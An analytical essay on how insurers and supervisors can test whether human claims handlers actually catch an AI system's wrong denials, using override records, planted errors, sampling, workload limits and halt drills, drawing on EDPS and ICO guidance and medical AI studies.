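In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI summarises a study it published in Science in October 2026. Its diagnostic system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

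The results show that a reviewer can be much less accurate than the system she reviews. But they compare the system's answers with the physicians' own, so they don't show what happens when a physician reviews the system's answers. She might recognise a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one, and could then order another test or ask a specialist.

Still, the physician has little room for mistakes. Out of 100 hard cases, the system gets 17 wrong. If she does as well on those 17 as on the rest, which is a generous assumption, she corrects about six. She then makes the overall results worse if she wrongly overrules more than six of the system's 83 correct diagnoses, or about 7 per cent. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected about 25 per cent of the correct advice they got, even with explanations.

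At that rate, human review would make ordinary office decisions less accurate too. If a system made 100 errors in 1,000 claims, reviewers like those participants would correct 38 of them but wrongly change 229 of the 900 correct outputs, leaving 291 errors. On these figures, checking every output would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 40 per cent of the time.

People seem to be poor at combining their own judgement with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgement as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. An earlier version (2023), which describes 227 radiologists, concludes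 that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case to a human or to the AI, and rarely to both.

A better system may also make its overseers less careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. That is sensible if the AI's confidence is justified, but it also means that people check its confident mistakes less closely.

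Yet the EDPS is only partly right to call it a flawed assumption that people and machines work better together. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast screening trial in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening by radiologists working with AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent with standard screening, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that using AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

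The trial is better evidence on whether to use AI in screening than the small experiments are, because it involved real patients and the AI's real error rate. But it is weak evidence on whether the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The total number of cancers found could have risen because the AI found some that radiologists would have overlooked, even if the radiologists overlooked others that the AI missed. The results also don't settle whether the AI would have done as well alone.

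The Swedish result is compatible with the NHS one. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the NHS test because the researchers chose the cases to include many AI errors. If an AI misses few cancers in ordinary screening, patients can benefit overall even though radiologists become less likely to catch the cancers it misses. The women with those cancers are still worse off than they would have been with two attentive radiologists.

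The Agarwal team's radiology study also found that the radiologists performed better when they had information about the patient that the AI didn't have. This supports having an insurer's handlers check only the files where they can get information the system lacks. It may be best to leave the score out of those files.

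## How can oversight be tested?

There seem to be no published experiments on whether claims handlers catch an AI system's mistakes, so an insurer has to test its own handlers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) contains most of the methods it would need. The EDPS wrote the checklist so that EU institutions could assess their own oversight, and says it isn't a formal compliance test. Insurers don't have to use it, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes it as useful to companies too.

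Seven of the checklist's items suit a claims desk: recording overrides, planting errors, sampling logs, limiting workloads, having two people check a case, having people decide without the system, and giving them the authority to halt it. The checklist sets no pass marks. For example, it includes tracking how many errors overseers detect but doesn't specify an acceptable detection rate. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which the checklist builds on, describes an urgent need for standard measures.

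### Two insurers with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software can count every rejected output. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement. DLA Piper likewise notes that an organisation with almost no overrides may have an excellent system or staff who rely on it too much.

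A hypothetical example shows how little one can conclude from the rate. At each of two health insurers, a system recommends 10,000 denials a month, and handlers check every one before any letter goes out.

| In one month | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials the system recommends | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong denials the handlers catch | 200 (half) | 90 (90%) |
| Correct denials the handlers overturn | 96 (1%) | 206 (about 2.1%) |
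| Total overrides | 296 | 296 |
| Wrong denials that remain | 200 | 10 |

Both insurers would report an override rate of about 3 per cent, but A wrongly denies treatment to 20 times as many patients as B.

Checking whether the overrides were justified doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a senior clinician at each insurer rereads the 296 overridden files, which takes about 49 hours at ten minutes a file. They find that 68 per cent of the overrides were right at A and only 30 per cent at B. Insurer A now looks much better, because nobody has checked for the errors its handlers missed.

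Override records are more useful for finding faults in the system. If handlers write down their reasons and cite an unread attachment in 60 of A's 200 justified overrides, the insurer knows what to fix. A high override rate can also be a warning about the system. The EDPS says an organisation shouldn't use a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm until it has dealt with the risks, though it doesn't define "frequent".

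Keeping these records can discourage overrides, as it did at the Polish job centres. An insurer could reduce this effect by asking handlers to explain briefly why they confirmed or rejected a denial. If only rejections require an explanation, a tired handler has an incentive to confirm.

### Planted errors

An insurer needs files for which it already knows the right answer to find out what its handlers miss. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing deliberate errors, or "red team" anomalies, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. The Global Privacy Assembly calls the same idea secret shopping. Airport security uses a version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted the item, so the method also trains them.

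Suppose insurer A mixes 100 planted wrong denials into a month's work and its handlers catch 50. If the planted files resemble the real errors, the handlers' true detection rate is probably between about 40 and 60 per cent. The range allows for chance in the choice of planted files. If the insurer planted only 20 files and its handlers caught 10, the range would be about 30 to 70 per cent, which is too wide to be very useful. If insurer B's handlers catch 90 out of 100, their range is about 83 to 94 per cent, so the test clearly distinguishes the two insurers.

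Insurer A can also use the result to estimate how many patients it has wrongly refused. Its clinician found that 200 overrides corrected real errors. If those were half of all the errors, the system made about 400, and about 200 went uncorrected. If they were between 40 and 60 per cent, between about 130 and 300 went uncorrected. The insurer can make this estimate without rereading the other 9,704 files.

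The estimate depends on planting errors that are as hard to spot as real ones. If A's testers planted obvious mistakes, such as a denial based on another patient's scan, the handlers might catch 80 of them. The insurer would then conclude that the system had made 250 errors and that only 50 had got through, when 200 actually had. Past refusals that the insurer reversed on appeal are a better source of test errors, but they include only errors that a patient noticed and contested. The testers should also plant some that patients are unlikely to discover. Vera Novak's file, with its score of 31 and its unopened letter, would be a good model for these.

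Planted wrong denials also can't show whether handlers overturn too many correct denials, because a handler who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 planted errors. The insurer therefore still needs to reread the overrides. That review would reveal that B's handlers had reversed 206 correct denials.

The results give managers a poor basis for ranking their staff. If 14 handlers share 100 planted files, each sees about seven. A handler who catches half of all errors in the long run has more than a one in five chance of catching two or fewer out of seven. A bonus based on that score would mostly reward luck, and handlers who feared a bad score might start rejecting anything that looked like a test.

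### Keeping the test away from customers

The EDPS recommends planting errors only when the test won't affect individuals or harm the overseers' performance. The riskiest method would be to change the system's recommendation on a live claim from approval to denial. If the handler missed the change, the test would cause a patient's claim to be refused.

It is safer to copy a closed claim, change the name, dates and other identifying details, and give the copy a hidden marker. Handlers must not see the marker, but the software that sends letters and makes payments must detect it and stop the file. The programs that produce the insurer's statistics also need to detect it and exclude the file. Otherwise, 100 invented patients could end up in the monthly refusal figures or in the data the vendor uses to retrain the system.

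A careful handler may want to phone the surgeon named in a test file, and the insurer shouldn't penalise her for doing what it would want in a real case. The file could list the number of a colleague who plays the surgeon. If the insurer can't arrange that, it can count the decision to call as a success and withdraw the file.

Reviewing planted files also takes time away from real ones. At ten minutes each, 100 planted files take about 17 hours, or 1 per cent of the month's work. The insurer should add these hours to its staffing so that patients don't wait longer.

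The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks organisations can help prevent a chilling effect by how they conduct and communicate their monitoring. An insurer could tell its handlers that it plants errors in files throughout the year, without saying which files, and show them afterwards what they missed. Surprise tests in a single week might produce a more dramatic result but would probably damage trust between handlers and their managers.

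If handlers miss half of the planted errors, real patients almost certainly received wrong refusals that month. Before planning training, the insurer should reopen the refusals most like those the handlers missed.

### How many handlers it takes

The checklist also calls for a maximum workload for each shift. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a handler who has 120 hours a month for files, after meetings, training and leave, can check 720 of them. An insurer with 10,000 files a month would need about 14 handlers. With five, each file would get 3.6 minutes.

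A supervisor can do this calculation before looking at any claims. It can show that an insurer has too few staff for the review it describes, but not whether handlers with enough time review claims well. Insurer A might have all 14 handlers, and they might still miss half of the errors.

The insurer also has to measure the ten minutes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests going through the process several times with the people who do the work, using synthetic data if necessary. The trial should include difficult claims, because an average based on short, simple ones would leave too little time for Novak's. The EDPS adds that people should have no other tasks while they oversee a system, and should get time to recover from demanding decisions.

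### A second reader or a hidden score

The EDPS wants more than one person to independently check decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also wants organisations to record how often these people disagree and to have a procedure for settling disagreements. The checks can be sequential, where the second person sees the first person's decision, or parallel, where neither sees the other's. The EDPS says parallel checks reduce the influence of the first judgement.

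A parallel check, in which two handlers independently read the same files, can show whether handlers miss errors at random or miss the same ones. If two handlers at insurer A read every file this way, each might catch half of the 400 wrong denials. If their misses are random, together they will catch about 300 and disagree on about 200. If both miss the same 200 because their screens hide scanned attachments, they will agree on every wrong denial, and the second handler will catch no additional errors. High agreement between two handlers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

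Checking everything twice would take about 28 handlers. A cheaper option is to have two people read a few hundred files to see whether they miss the same errors, then double-check only the denials that could do the most harm.

The checklist also recommends periodically testing how people decide without the system. The insurer could combine this with planted errors by adding a second batch of 100 files, similar in difficulty to the first, with the score and recommendation hidden. If A's handlers wrongly refuse only 20 of these claims but confirmed 50 of the planted denials when they could see the score, the score is probably causing some of their errors. The insurer could then show it later or leave it out. If the handlers wrongly refuse about 50 in both batches, hiding the score won't help, and the more likely cause is missing information, too little time or a lack of expertise.

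### Can anyone stop the system?

An override changes only one denial, so a handler who notices the same fault in several files also needs a way to stop the system from repeating it. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause or halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem.

An insurer can test this authority with a drill. A tester gives a handler evidence of a serious fault, and the insurer measures how long the system keeps recommending denials. It also checks whether the waiting claims reach people who can decide them. As with planted errors, the insurer should run the drill on a copy of the system or during a quiet period, so that it doesn't delay patients' treatment.

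Insurer A's system recommends 10,000 denials a month, or 500 a day over 20 working days. If a handler reports a problem on Monday morning and her managers don't halt the system until Thursday morning, it recommends another 1,500 denials in the meantime. At A's usual rates, 60 of those are wrong and the handlers miss 30 of them. The drill may also show that nobody on duty has the authority to halt the system, or that the only person who knows how to halt it works for the vendor.

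### What a sample finds

The checklist gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs and calls for the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. At insurer A, a 10 per cent sample of the recommended denials would contain 1,000 files and about 40 of the 400 errors. An auditor could read them in 167 hours and might find that 25 of the 40 involved scanned letters. But the sample would leave out the other 360 patients with a wrong denial, and if the insurer checked only the sample, their denials would be sent without anyone reading them.

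The auditor has to read the files as well as the logs, because a log of Novak's claim would look normal. The auditor also needs to catch more of the 40 than the handlers, who would catch only about 20.

A uniform sample can miss a problem that affects few people. If the system mishandles 20 files a month from patients whose doctors write in another language, a 10 per cent sample will contain two of them on average, and in about one month in eight it will contain none. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An insurer could read all the foreign-language files and 5 per cent of the routine ones.

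### When a sample is enough

In Britain, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) rejects ad hoc spot checks as a form of meaningful human involvement. A decision that nobody checks does not meet the standard, even if someone carefully checked the one before it. A person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision. This guidance is a draft, and in mid-November *AdTech 3.0* (2026), also from the ICO, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

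An insurer can still use samples to monitor decisions that the law allows it to automate. A British motor insurer that lets software refuse applicants, and gives those applicants the required safeguards, could review one refusal in ten to check how well the software works, but it couldn't claim that a person was involved in the other nine.

The Global Privacy Assembly accepts sampling only where checking each decision is impracticable, and insurers will be tempted to interpret "impracticable" too broadly. A health insurer that refuses 10,000 claims a month can hire the fourteen handlers needed to check them, despite the expense. If a handler costs €60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs €10, which is very little for a decision about €6,300 of rehabilitation but a lot for an €80 claim for a delayed suitcase.

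Sampling is a reasonable substitute when a mistake does the customer little harm, the insurer can fully correct it later, and the customer is likely to notice it. Automatic approvals and small claims for money usually qualify, but refusals of urgent treatment don't.

As an intermediate option, an insurer could hold each day's 500 denials until an auditor has read 50 of them, and have all 500 read if she finds an error. The EDPS describes sampling as inherently retrospective, but this check would take place before the denials go out. An auditor who recognised every error would trigger a full check on nearly nine days out of ten at insurer A, where 4 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, and on about four days out of ten at insurer B. On the other days, any errors among B's 450 unread denials would go out, so this method suits decisions of moderate importance better than refusals of urgent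 care.

### What a supervisor can ask to see

A supervisor doesn't need to run all these tests itself. The NAIC's draft questions already ask whether there is a human in the loop, and a supervisor could follow up by asking for evidence of what that person achieves:

- **Planted errors.** The results and the files themselves, so that the supervisor can judge whether the errors were too easy.
- **Overrides.** The reasons handlers gave, what a second reader thought of them, and any changes the insurer made to the system as a result.
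- **Workload.** The number of files, handlers and hours, with the spread of times per file. An average of ten minutes can conceal a thousand files that got 20 seconds.
- **Halts.** Who can stop the system, how long it took last time, and what happened to the waiting claims.
- **Complete files.** A random sample that the supervisor has chosen, including attachments and a log of who opened them.

DLA Piper would also check the outcomes of appeals and whether an organisation can reconstruct how it reached a decision. Insurers that buy their software need to cover log-keeping in the contract, because the vendor may not otherwise keep the logs needed to do this.

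The supervisor should ask for separate figures for approvals and refusals. In recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* points out that a manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. An insurer could have the same problem. If its handlers spent 20 minutes on each expensive approval and 20 seconds on each refusal, the average would look respectable and hide how little time they spent on refusals.

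A high rate of agreement should prompt the supervisor to ask for files. Similarly, in 2019 the ICO wanted risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), these reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated.

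Insurers that write their own tests have an incentive to make them easy. A supervisor could avoid this by preparing one set of invented claims, taking medical advice on the right answers, and having several insurers plant the claims among real ones. The results would be much easier to compare between insurers than override rates. The supervisor would have to replace the claims regularly, because handlers who moved from one insurer to another would recognise them.
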